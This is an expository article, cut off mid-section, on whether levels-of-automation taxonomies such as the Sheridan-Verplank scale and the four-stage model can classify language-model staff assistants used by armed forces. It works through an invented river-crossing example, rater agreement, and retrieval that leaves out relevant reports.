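# Levels-of-automation taxonomies applied to language-model staff assistants

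## What staff assistants do and what automation levels were meant to settle

Levels-of-automation taxonomies classify work that people share with machines. Human-factors engineers, who study how people perform with the equipment they use, have developed them since the 1970s for undersea vehicles, aircraft cockpits and control rooms. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review for the US Air Force, defines a level of automation as the amount of control or authority a machine has over a given task or function. Engineers use the levels to compare designs, predict how well people will perform with them, and advise on how much to automate.

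Armed forces now use staff assistants, language-model systems that answer a staff officer's questions in conversation and draft staff products such as summaries, assessments and orders. In a single reply, a staff assistant can gather reports, interpret them, recommend a plan and write the order to carry it out. The early taxonomists of automation did not have such systems in mind. It is an open question whether their schemes can still classify them, and much design advice depends on the answer.

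### What a staff does for a commander

A military staff is the group of officers and sergeants who do a commander's information work. The U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0* (2012), a doctrine manual that the Army has since replaced, describes the staff's role as helping the commander understand situations and make and implement decisions.

The U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) assigns staff work to particular officers. The intelligence officer gathers and analyses information on the enemy, the terrain, the weather and the civilian population. The operations officer coordinates the parts of the operation and authenticates every plan and order. Staff officers settle some matters within the authority that the commander delegates, but the commander keeps the final decision and responsibility. The 2014 edition is no longer current. *New and updated field manuals aid commanders,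 staffs* (Stenson, 2022) reported that the Army moved its planning material into a separate manual in 2022. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) bars commanders from delegating some products, including the commander's intent, the unit's mission statement and the planning guidance.

Military staffs plan by following the military decision-making process, which has seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, development of courses of action (candidate plans), analysis of them by war game, comparison, approval, and production of the order. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, presents the process as a way of applying critical and creative thinking to a problem and warns staffs against treating it as a formality.

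*Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (Harrell, 2026) describes how the steps fit into a division's day. A morning update brief serves as a small mission analysis, a working group develops courses of action, a later brief gets one approved, and a fragmentary order (a short amendment to the standing order) sends it to the brigades. Divisions tend to squeeze developing and analyzing courses of action into one meeting. Harrell thinks this does not work, because the analysis needs finished courses of action. He also defends handing a plan from the plans cell to the cell that prepares the next fight. Some units avoid the handover by having one planner follow the plan throughout, but Harrell prefers a new team, which will ask questions and find what the first team stopped seeing after days with the same problem.

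Both points seem to be about checking. When staff work passes from one person to another in steps, someone other than the author looks at it along the way. A single reply that contains the assessment, the recommendation and the order has no such checks between them unless the staff adds them back.

With or without an assistant, the commander sees a selection of the available information. Under the Army's manual on command and control, staffs should display only what bears on the commander's decisions and leave out unnecessary detail. Officers and sergeants have always dropped most of the night's reports before the morning brief, but the commander can ask them why they left a report out.

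### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, based on patterns in a very large body of training text. Its input, called the prompt, contains the officer's question, standing instructions from the developers, and usually the earlier turns of the conversation.

The model's training ended weeks or months ago, so it contains nothing about last night. Ordinary software has to supply that information, in a step called retrieval. A common method turns the question and each stored passage into lists of numbers, which are similar when the meanings are similar. The software then copies the passages closest to the question into the prompt. Other systems match keywords, and many do both. All of them limit how much they copy, because a prompt has limited room and every added page takes time to process.

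The model then generates the answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on the prompt and on what it has already written. A recommendation in the fourth paragraph therefore builds on the assessment in the second, even if that assessment is wrong. A report that retrieval left out has no influence on the answer. The model generates the citations too. A citation can show that a document exists and contains a certain statement, but not that the document is the reason for the conclusion.

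Some assistants can also call tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a request for a route calculation. Other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the prompt. An assistant that can use tools to act on other systems, as well as write text, is called an agent.

In an invented example, a brigade receives 40 reports overnight, and an officer asks the assistant where the enemy reserve will cross the river and what to do about it. Retrieval passes 12 of the reports to the model. The assistant cites 5 of them, names the north bridge as the crossing point, recommends moving the anti-tank company there, and drafts the order. Of the 28 reports the model did not receive, 2 mention fording equipment in the south.

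This can happen without any malfunction. The question was about a reserve and a crossing, so a keyword search or a comparison of meanings may miss a line about snorkel kits on a trailer. Every sentence in the answer can be faithful to the report it cites, and the officer can open all 5 cited reports, find them accurate, and still send the company to the wrong end of the river. The model also received 7 reports that it did not cite, and the answer doesn't show whether they supported the north bridge, contradicted it, or were unrelated to it.

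What an assistant does for a staff depends partly on what its user asks. In the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, Captain Regina Ebell, one of the students who built a staff agent at the college, says the lesson she valued most was not to ask a single question and accept the first answer. Her team had to narrow the model down with a series of more precise prompts.

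### Assistants in use and on trial

The most widely available assistant is GenAI.mil, the internal AI platform of the US Department of War (the Defense Department's current name). It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. Fortune (2026) reports 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million. In June, the Department of War (2026) had counted more than 1.6 million, with tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents in the first six months. The user totals include everyone who has ever used the platform. The average is somewhere between a dozen and sixty prompts per person over those six months, so many users are unlikely to work with it every day. The figures also do not separate staff work from leave requests and e-mail. The river question may not go to this platform at all,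 because the Gemini version is cleared for Impact Level 5, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. That level covers controlled unclassified information but not secret material, and reports on an enemy reserve would often be secret.

Palantir's Maven Smart System is closer to operations. Stenson (2026), in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*, describes it as a tool that processes battlefield data, including imagery and full-motion video, and says the Army is preparing an eight-hour course for its operators. Every US combatant command was using it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Bloomberg (2026) added that Maven had integrated Anthropic's Claude and that US forces were using the system widely in operations against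 Iran. NATO bought its own version in March 2025 and said, in a statement quoted by Janes, that its AI included large language models and other applications. That version reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 and is accredited for NATO's classified network. NATO (2026) says it can run any AI model, such as Mistral's or Meta's. Maven is a map and data platform with language models attached, so only part of it is a staff assistant in the sense used here. Public accounts rarely make clear which part an officer was using.

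Several other systems are prototypes or testbeds, and these go straight for the planning.

- **Thunderforge.** The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract in March 2025, with US commands in the Pacific and Europe as the first users. DefenseScoop (2025) lists planning aid, decision support and automated workflows among its purposes, and Defense One (2025) adds campaign development and the allocation of resources across a theatre. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* later had the Pacific command about to use the work in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise, against a simulated enemy.
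- **CamoGPT.** This is the Army's own assistant. With GenAI.mil now open to the whole Army, the service keeps CamoGPT as a place to test agents, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Earlier, in the exercise Swift Response 25, an artillery brigade and V Corps used it to generate courses of action for targeting and compared them with human ones. The Field Artillery Professional Bulletin claims less work for the staff and faster decisions, though the brigade that ran the pilot also did the comparison.
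- **COA-GPT.** Goecks (2024), in *COA-GPT*, put excerpts from doctrine into the prompt, had the model produce courses of action within seconds, and let a commander revise them by feedback. The test was a militarised version of the computer game StarCraft II. By July 2026 the system was a testbed in a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, where leaders could direct it by drawing on a shared map. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), how generative AI shifts the responsibilities of a planning staff is a matter for future work.

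The Command and General Staff College has also compared a staff of 14 students with a team of 2 students and a set of AI agents, in mission analysis only (*Enhancing Mission Analysis*, Small Wars Journal, 2026). The groups differed in both size and tools, so it is hard to attribute a difference in results to either.

The most detailed account of actual staff work comes from three officers of a brigade in the 101st Airborne Division, who wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point about an exercise at Fort Polk. Their staff used AI tools for five jobs: extracting tasks and deadlines from the division's order, drafting the mission analysis, turning a planner's spoken walkthrough into a formatted order, updating timelines and matrices to reflect changes, and generating awkward questions for a coordination meeting. The spoken walkthrough took twenty minutes, and the staff had a first draft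 of the brigade order thirty minutes later. They produced three full orders, each in about twenty-three hours. The officers judge this to be much faster than most brigades manage, but they had no second brigade working without the tools for comparison.

The officers deliberately kept AI out of developing the courses of action. The plans officer did this by hand, at the map, with the commander and the operations officer. These officers considered that the most important finding of the exercise. Yet COA-GPT and the CamoGPT pilot were meant to generate courses of action. Soldiers in the same army, with similar technology, have divided the work between humans and machines differently, and each group thinks its own division is sensible.

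### What to automate, and how far

Function allocation means deciding which parts of a task the human does and which the machine does. In 1951, the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues made the classic attempt at a rule for this. In a report on air traffic control, they listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. They judged people better at detecting faint signals, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling the relevant fact at the right moment, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at quick and precise responses, repetitive work, short-term storage, deductive reasoning (including computation) and doing many things at once. A designer who accepted the Fitts list could go through a job line by line and assign each function to whichever was better at it.

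In 1963, Nehemiah Jordan objected that the list compares people and machines as rival components, when they are complementary. An engineer who can describe a function precisely enough to make the comparison can probably build a machine to do it, and the human side of the list shrinks as machines improve.

Language models also do not fit Fitts's division of work, which gave judgement to people and arithmetic to machines. The officers at Fort Polk found the AI tool faster and less error-prone than manual scanning at pulling implied tasks out of a long order, which takes something like judgement about what matters. They also caught invented names for control measures (the lines and points that regulate movement on a map) and time and distance calculations that were wrong by thirty to sixty minutes.

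The list also has a limit that doesn't depend on whether people or machines are better at a function. It assigns each function to one or the other, but in much automation they share it. The machine proposes and the person approves, or the machine acts unless the person objects. Levels of automation were meant to describe these shared functions. They split the designer's problem into what to automate and how far to automate it.

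Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Its ten levels run from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything. The levels in between differ mainly in who chooses and whether the human can approve the choice, veto it or only learn of it.

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens also classified automation by which part of the work the machine does. Their four-stage model divides a task into information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation, and each stage can have its own level of automation.

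How far to automate mattered because people who watch a machine do the work lose track of the situation, and then perform badly when the machine fails and they have to take over. The National Academies attribute this to poor monitoring and misplaced trust, weak feedback from the machine, and lower engagement among people who have less to do. Most research on levels of automation has tried to find designs that reduce this problem.

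Critics cited by the National Academies, including the Defense Science Board in 2012, object that levels-of-automation taxonomies lack a scientific basis, assume a fixed division of work, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who built taxonomies of their own, replied in 2018 that levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, that they connect design choices to human performance, and that a level can change while the system runs. The National Academies' committee considers the criticisms refuted, but Endsley chaired that committee, so its verdict should carry less weight than the experiments behind it.

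### Four tests for a taxonomy

For staff assistants, the dispute becomes easier to handle if the taxonomies have to serve specific purposes. A designer or a commander would need four things from them.

**Do raters agree on the class?** Two engineers who read the log of the river-crossing reply may assign it different levels. One may see a recommendation that awaits approval, while the other may count the draft order as the beginning of an action. Raw agreement overstates a scale's reliability because raters sometimes agree by chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Two raters who agree on 70 of 100 replies, when chance alone would give 40, have a kappa of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If kappa is low, the other tests hardly matter, because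 a label that depends on the rater can't predict much.

A staff assistant's level of automation can change from one prompt to the next. At 06:00 it might list every report that mentions the river, and at 06:01 it might draft an order, with no change to the software. By contrast, the Air Force's automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes over a fighter's controls whenever a crash into terrain is imminent, regardless of what the pilot is thinking about. Defenders of levels can answer that levels may shift over time. The literature distinguishes adaptive automation, in which the system sets the level, from adaptable automation, in which the operator does. But an officer who adds "and what should we do about it" has in some sense raised the level, perhaps without noticing that there was a level to set.

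**Does the taxonomy separate designs that differ?** Suppose one version of the assistant shows all 40 reports on a map and highlights the 12 that went to the model, while another shows only the 5 that the answer cites. Both recommend the north bridge and wait for approval. The officer has some chance of noticing the fording equipment with the first version, but almost none with the second. A taxonomy that puts both versions in the same class does not capture the difference that matters most in this case.

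The levels were meant to predict human performance. This is the most expensive claim to test because it takes experiments with people. The National Academies predict that AI that completes a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it, will leave people furthest out of the loop and most exposed when it is wrong. This prediction closely fits the river-crossing reply. For the officer at dawn, a useful prediction would cover how often people in that position look for the other 28 reports, and whether a different design would make them look more often. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that the Army has experimented with generative AI in planning events for several years, but that its true effect on human cognition and decision-making is still unexplored.

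## Rating a conversational answer on the Sheridan-Verplank scale

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how an operator can remotely control an undersea vehicle, including its arms and sensors, as it searches for and recovers objects. It gives particular attention to supervisory control, in which the operator instructs a partly automatic machine and monitors its work instead of steering each movement. The operator and the computer then share decisions, and the Sheridan-Verplank scale describes ten ways to share a decision.

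### The ten levels

In the 1978 report, the scale had separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does, with arrows joining the steps. Most engineers know it from the short list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which omits the columns and arrows. Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich, who criticize designing by levels, use level 6 to show what the short list leaves out. There, level 6 is a single line about a computer that allows a limited time for a veto before it acts. In the columns, it is an exchange that includes the human's work of reading the message, judging the plan and stopping it in time, which a designer who has only the short list can easily forget.

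The table paraphrases the 2000 list. Its last column applies the river-crossing example to all ten levels, including those that an assistant without tools cannot reach.

| Level | What the computer does | What this would mean at the river |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The officer reads the 40 reports and plans alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | The assistant lists every possible response to the enemy reserve |
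| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | The assistant lists three responses |
| 4 | Suggests one | The assistant recommends moving the anti-tank company to the north bridge |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | It sends the order once the officer agrees |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It sends the order after ten minutes unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | It sends the order and tells the officer |
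| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | It sends the order and tells the officer who asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | It sends the order and may or may not mention it |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | It sends the order and takes no account of the officer |

The wording of the scale varies. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, an article for air traffic controllers and pilots, printed a nine-level version that omits the level at which the computer decides whether to inform the human. At level 2 of this version, the computer suggests "many" alternatives instead of a complete set, and at level 3 it ranks them by priority. Other authors have made larger changes. Deakin University's *Automation framework* (2018) counted 19 distinct levels across the literature, although a single scale rarely has more than ten.

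### How the officer's wording sets the level

Rated as advice, the river-crossing answer is at level 4 because it recommends one plan, which the officer can ignore. If the officer had asked for options, the same software would have written a list, which belongs near level 2 or 3.

If the officer had only asked which reports mention the river, no level would fit. Level 1 would be wrong because the assistant has helped, and level 2 would be wrong because it has offered no alternatives. SmartData Collective, a practitioners' blog, called this gap odd because so many decision aids only present information. The four-stage model does cover such help.

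An officer can raise a staff assistant's level of automation by adding one clause to the question. With an underwater arm, whoever writes the control software sets the level by deciding whether the arm waits for approval. Designers of data-analysis tools also choose the level. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) rated 36 tools in which people and software analyse data together. One of them, Voyager, worked out the whole design of a chart by itself. Its successor, Voyager 2, worked out only part of the design and left the rest to the user. The developers needed a new version of the program to lower the level.

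Operators could change levels of automation long before language models. In aviation, Sheridan writes, nearly all automation leaves the choice of mode to the pilot or controller. But a pilot chooses from a fixed set of named modes, and the cockpit displays the current one. Even so, crews sometimes miss a mode change. In 2013, a pilot landing Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco chose an autopilot mode that made the aircraft begin to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode that does not control airspeed. The pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and an observer all missed the change, and the aircraft struck the seawall short of the runway. A conversation with a staff assistant has no named modes, and usually nothing on the screen shows the officer that the assistant has gone from listing options to recommending.

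Developers keep some influence through the standing instructions in the prompt. They can tell the model to always offer three options and never choose among them. This works as long as the model follows the instruction when a planner asks which option it would pick.

### Options from an unknown set

Level 2 requires a complete set of alternatives, and some problems have one. The earliest tool in the scoping review helped with travel planning and flight scheduling, and it offered the user every available search algorithm and the entire space of solutions. A rater can check whether software like that offers a complete set.

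Nobody has a complete list of what a brigade can do about an enemy reserve. A model asked for all the options writes one after another and stops when the text seems finished. Suppose it offers six: move the anti-tank company, mine the approach, destroy the bridge, shell the assembly area, ask the division for helicopters, or hold a force back behind the bridge. All six assume that the enemy will use the north bridge, because the two reports of fording equipment never reached the model. The officer may find the list thorough, choose well from it, and still leave the southern bank undefended.

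A strict rater would therefore never give such a list level 2, even if it is labeled complete. Level 3 is closer but does not quite fit, because a computer that narrows a selection starts from a larger one, as a route planner does when it compares thousands of routes and shows the best three. The model may never have evaluated a seventh option. An officer who knows that the software has discarded worse alternatives has some reason to stop looking for others, but a generated list does not provide that reason.

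Under Sheridan's 2014 wording, the same six options would be at level 2, because there are many of them and the computer hasn't ranked them. They would move to level 3 if the officer or the rater took the numbering for a ranking. Language models often write a short list and then name a favourite. SmartData Collective complained that the scale had no place for several alternatives with one favourite. Level 3 would cover such an answer in the 2014 wording, but in the 2000 list it falls between levels 3 and 4.

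### Why levels 5 to 10 are empty

From level 5 upwards, the computer carries out the action, which an assistant that only writes text can't do. Its draft order has no effect until somebody sends it, and Army doctrine requires the operations officer to authenticate the order first. The upper levels become relevant when the assistant is an agent. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) draws a similar line for chemistry laboratories. It classes a system that proposes procedures as "advisory", the lowest level on its scale, if a human selects and executes every action.

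*A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* applies a different idea of action when it rates Voyager. Voyager only puts a chart on the screen, but the review uses it as its example of the highest level found, at which a system acts on its own and informs the human (level 7 of the 2000 list). This makes sense if the task is to make a chart, because Voyager has then completed the task. By the same reasoning, a staff assistant that writes an order and displays it is at level 7 for drafting the order and at level 4 for moving the company, so the rater has to name the function before giving the number.

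In practice, conversational answers may also reach the upper levels. Suppose an officer has forwarded the last thirty drafts without reading them. The thirty-first goes out because the assistant wrote it. The officer could open it to learn what it contains, which is roughly level 8, where the computer acts and informs the human on request. The software is still at level 4 in that nothing goes out if the officer falls asleep, but level 4 wrongly describes who decided where the company went.

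The FAA's *OUFPMS Report* (2013) describes a similar habit among airline crews. A working group of the US aviation regulator and the industry studied how crews use the systems that manage an aircraft's flight path. Observers on ordinary flights commonly saw crews skip some of the required cross-checks of entries in the flight management computer. This rarely led to harm, because the data were usually right. One airline called it a "lack of suspicion" and began trying to train its crews to be suspicious. The working group doubted that tougher procedures would help. Some airlines also worried that pilots lose their feel for a correct number when they no longer calculate it themselves. The same could happen to a planner who no longer works out march times.

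This evidence makes it plausible that staff officers habitually forward drafts unread, but it doesn't show how common the habit is. Pilots also have a better reason not to check, because other crews have usually already selected the departure route in the database and found it correct. A model writes each order afresh, so thirty good drafts are weaker evidence that the next one will be good.

### Agreement, stability and separation

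Two raters can agree on everything an answer contains and still give it different levels. Suppose 60 of 100 logged replies recommend a plan and include a draft order, and the other 40 list options. One rater treats the draft as advice and gives the 60 replies level 4. The other treats drafting as the action, as in the rating of Voyager, and gives them level 7. Both give the 40 lists level 3, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.40. Level 3 is the only level both raters use, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. Kappa is (0.40 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.29, which is poor.

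The numbers are invented, but the disagreement is realistic. Even the scoping review gives two counts of the tools that offer a few options, 20 of 36 in one passage and 18 in another. This may be a slip, or some tools may fit two levels. Raters could probably avoid most such disagreement by settling on one edition of the scale, naming the function being rated and adopting a rule for lists that recommend one option, though nobody seems to have published a test of this on staff assistants.

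Keeping the level stable is harder, because the level describes a single reply, not the software. *OS-MAP* (2025), a benchmark of 416 tasks for agents that operate a computer, shows that one task, changing the wallpaper, can fall at any of its own five levels, depending on how the user and agent divide the planning and execution. Dupo, a charting tool in the scoping review, works at two levels, but a separate module recommends a single next step, so the user can at least see which part is in use. A staff assistant gives every kind of answer in the same window. If an army orders "a level 3 assistant", no supplier can therefore promise to deliver one.

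A staff could still rate every reply in a month's log. It might find that its planners asked for a single recommendation nine times out of ten and rarely asked for alternatives. A commander would want to know that, but it would describe how the planners use the assistant rather than the assistant itself.

The scale does separate some designs that differ, such as an assistant that gives an officer three options to compare and one that gives a single recommendation and leaves the officer to think of alternatives. But an assistant without tools can use at most levels 2 to 4, and level 2 requires a complete set of options, which is out of reach for most staff problems. The tools in the scoping review occupy only five of the ten levels, and about half of them are at the level where the computer offers a few options.

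The two river-crossing designs are both at level 4, although one shows all 40 reports on a map and the other shows only the 5 cited in the answer. Levels 2 to 4 describe how many alternatives the human gets, and levels 5 to 10 describe who can stop the action and who is told about it. None of these levels describes the evidence the human can see.

### Older objections to a single line

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to putting the levels on a single line because, in his view, it implies that more automation always means less human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) puts the two on separate axes. Airbags and pacemakers have high automation and low human control because they must act before anyone could decide. Playing the piano has high human control and low automation, which people prefer. Mousetraps are low on both. For complex and poorly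 understood tasks, Shneiderman wants designs that are high on both, such as surgical robots that let surgeons make more precise incisions. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control. His example of too much automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had an automatic system that the manual left out and that pilots were not trained to override.

The second axis helps distinguish between staff assistants at the same level. One assistant might only return a finished answer, while another also lets the officer strike out a report, add the southern ford as an assumption and have the plan rewritten. Both do the same amount of work and both are at level 4, but the officer has more control over the second. The one-dimensional scale doesn't show this difference because it combines the amount of work the machine does and its authority into one quantity, even though a level 4 assistant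 can read 12 reports and write four pages without having authority over anything.

On authority alone, though, there is a real trade-off, because an order either waits for the officer's approval or it doesn't. Shneiderman also goes too far when he reads both the levels and the four stages as implying that full automation is the goal. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) used levels to argue for restraint, advising designers to go no further than a suggestion where uncertainty and risk are greater. Shneiderman himself quotes Sheridan's 2000 remark that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. Shneiderman's own axes run from low to high without defined steps, so raters would have to agree on steps before they could use the axes.

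According to the FAA working group, several airlines wrote a simple hierarchy of explicit automation levels into their operating policies. After using the levels in training and in flight, they concluded that the definitions assumed a linear hierarchy that does not exist. Pilots select the autopilot, the flight director (which displays steering guidance), the autothrottle and the flight management system independently and in various combinations. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whichever combination suits the situation.

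The hierarchy failed because many combinations of features cannot be ranked without inventing a rule. If a pilot can switch four features on or off independently, there are 16 combinations and 120 pairs of combinations. In 65 pairs, one combination contains everything in the other and something more, so it clearly has more automation. In the other 55, each combination has something the other lacks, as when one has the autopilot without the autothrottle and the other has the autothrottle without the autopilot. Staff assistants have the same problem, because an officer can have the assistant retrieve reports without recommending anything, or paste in reports and ask for a recommendation without any retrieval.

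One remedy is to use a separate scale for each stage of the work or each function of the system. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, warn that this may produce descriptions of individual cases rather than general predictions that designers can use. They are responding to Kaber, who defends levels as handy, as the best that human-factors researchers can currently offer designers, and as good enough for SAE, the engineering society whose levels of driving automation the car industry uses. They reply that a tool that predicts poorly is not very handy and that the lack of a substitute is no reason to keep it. They add that SAE's levels are a negotiated simplification that leaves out automatic emergency braking.

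Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 meeting of petroleum engineers, where a speaker who had reviewed the Sheridan-Verplank scale for drilling automation asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. That is weak evidence, especially as reported by two critics. The airlines' experience deserves more weight, because they wrote levels into policy, trained crews on them and then gave them up. *Safety and Automation in Aviation*, a set of slides on lessons from the cockpit, is milder, concluding that levels are useful for communicating ideas about automation but can be hard to put into operation. That seems about right for a staff as well. A commander who hears that a system "sends unless stopped" has learned something important about it, even if nobody can rank all of its features on a single scale.

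### Rating the permitted role

The scale is best defended as a rating of the role a procedure permits the machine to play, whatever the software might write from one prompt to the next. A brigade's standing procedure could say that the assistant may propose up to three courses of action, that a planner chooses, and that the operations officer reads and authenticates the order. The assistant's role would then stay at level 3 from one prompt to the next, and two raters who read the procedure would probably agree on that level. The staff at Fort Polk had a similar rule for developing courses of action, which they kept at level 1 although the tools could certainly have written some.

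The airlines' levels also defined permitted roles, and they failed. The FAA working group attributes the trouble to ranking combinations of features. A procedure can instead rate one function at a time by who chooses the action and who can stop it. The airlines' experience is therefore stronger evidence against giving the whole assistant one level than against giving each function its own.

Critics also object that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber lists this objection, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. It matters less on a staff than in a self-driving car because Army doctrine leaves the final decision and the responsibility with the commander at every level.

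Compliance is a more serious difficulty. The FAA working group found that pilots depart from standard procedures when the procedures don't match the situation, when they have too much to do, when the rules are too detailed, and when departing seems to have no bad consequences. All four conditions could easily hold in a command post before dawn. Suppose the procedure allows the model to offer three options. If the planner asks which is best and the model answers, the staff has moved to level 4 without anyone deciding to. An inspector can still compare the log with the written level, but that level is a poor guide to what the officer had on the screen when the company moved.

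The defence does not help with the two displays either, because a procedure that permits a recommendation permits it both from the assistant that maps all 40 reports and from the one that shows only 5. The brigade could require somebody to look through the 28 reports that the model never received. This rule would probably help the southern bank more than moving the assistant from level 4 to level 3, but no level on the scale corresponds to it.

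## Sorting a conversational answer into the four stages

The two river-crossing displays get the same level on the Sheridan-Verplank scale because the scale covers only the choice of an action and what follows from it. The four-stage model also covers the work before the choice. Parasuraman and colleagues based the model on a simple account of how people handle information: they take it in, work out what it means, choose what to do, and do it. A machine can assist with or take over any of these steps.

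### What belongs to each stage

Information acquisition means sensing and registering data. A radar that sweeps the sky in a fixed pattern does this at a low level. At a higher level, software sorts the incoming data by priority or highlights part of it, as when an air traffic controller's display marks one aircraft as a possible problem. Highlighting leaves the raw data (the original reports or sensor readings) in view, while filtering shows the controller only the items the software has picked. Parasuraman and colleagues expected highlighting and filtering to affect people's performance differently.

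Information analysis means drawing inferences from the data. A simple form is prediction, such as a cockpit display that projects the course of another aircraft. A more advanced form is integration, which combines several readings into one value. The most complex examples in the 2000 paper are "information managers", programs that give the user context-dependent summaries of data. A staff assistant's summary of 12 reports reasonably fits that description.

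Decision selection means choosing among alternatives. One example is an expert system, a program with if-then rules, that advises pilots on a route around bad weather. Unlike a pure inference, such advice depends on assumptions about how good or bad the possible outcomes would be. A forecast that a storm will cross the route at noon doesn't depend on what a detour is worth, but advice to fly around the storm does, even if the programmer never wrote that assumption down. The Sheridan-Verplank scale supplies the levels for this stage.

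Action implementation is the stage of carrying out the chosen action, and automating it replaces the human's hand or voice with a machine. A photocopier that sorts, collates and staples automates more of this stage than one that only copies. In air traffic control, a controller who has decided to pass an aircraft to the next sector can complete the transfer with a single key press.

Parasuraman and colleagues called their four-stage model a simplification of human thinking, accepted that the stages overlap in time, and expected new technology to require new levels. They wanted a structure that designers could use, so the overlap between a language model's stages is a weak objection. A better objection would be that sorting a language model's work into stages no longer helps anybody design or judge it.

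### Separate stages in an air-defence battery

The American Patriot air-defence system is an example of a system that fits the model. The radar finds and tracks objects in the air. Software uses each object's flight path and its response to identification signals to classify it, for example as an aircraft or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars). The system then ranks the threats and proposes which to engage, and a launcher fires the interceptor. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to order each engagement, while in automatic mode the system engages unless an operator stops it. Switching modes changes how the decision to fire is made, but not how the radar and the classification software work.

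In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The software's criteria covered such missiles from around the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado had not answered the identification signals, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given its crew a wider picture. The battery's crew fired in self-defence at what their screen showed as a missile coming towards them.

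These findings fit easily into the four-stage model. The missing identification reply and the missing communications belong to acquisition, the broad criteria to analysis, and the order to fire to decision selection. Action implementation worked correctly, since the launcher fired as ordered. Engineers could tighten the criteria without changing anything else. Separating the stages let the investigators find the faults and propose a remedy for each, but it did not protect the Tornado, because the missile crew had very little time and acted on a wrong classification.

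The 2000 paper has its own air-defence example, the THAAD system against ballistic missiles. It rates THAAD's automation as high in the first three stages and low in action implementation, which leaves the launch under human control.

### The river-crossing reply, sentence by sentence

Suppose the assistant's reply to the officer at the river contains seven sentences. The last one comes from the draft order.

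| Sentence in the reply | Most natural stage | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Five reports since midnight concern the enemy reserve. | Information acquisition | Little |
| Report 7 puts a tank column on the northern road at 02:40. | Information acquisition | The model has reworded the report, which is a small act of analysis |
| Together, the reports show the reserve heading for the river in two groups. | Information analysis (integration) | Little |
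| It could reach the river by 09:00. | Information analysis (prediction) | Little |
| The likely crossing is the north bridge. | Information analysis (prediction) | The officer asked what to do, so naming one site may already be advice |
| Move the anti-tank company to the north bridge. | Decision selection | Little |
| The anti-tank company occupies positions at the north bridge by 08:00. | Action implementation | Nothing happens until somebody sends the order, so this may only be a more detailed decision |

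The retrieval software did the most damage when it left out 28 reports, including the two that mentioned fording equipment. The table has no row for this step because no sentence in the reply mentions it. The opening sentence comes closest, but an officer could easily read it as describing all of the night's reports.

Retrieval is a separate component of the software, as the radar is of the Patriot. An engineer can have it log which reports it chose, or make it pass on 20 reports instead of 12, without changing the model. An officer who has only the reply sees none of this. *When the source is a bot*, an article on how people judge AI-generated content, argues that generative AI in general narrows information through filtering that users can rarely inspect or contest. Whether a staff can inspect the filtering is partly a matter of choice, because whoever runs the retrieval software can put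 its log on the screen.

The boundary between acquisition and analysis is less clear when the model writes its own search terms, reads the results and searches again. If the first results point to the north bridge, the model may search for "north bridge" next and find more reports about it. Some of the analysis then steers later acquisition. Parasuraman and colleagues allowed for overlapping stages, but a rater who wants to know why the fording reports are missing now has to examine the model's choice of search terms as well as the retrieval software.

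### When a forecast is also a recommendation

"The likely crossing is the north bridge" looks like plain analysis, since it states a probability and doesn't mention consequences. It may also settle where to put the company, depending on how much harm a crossing at each site would do.

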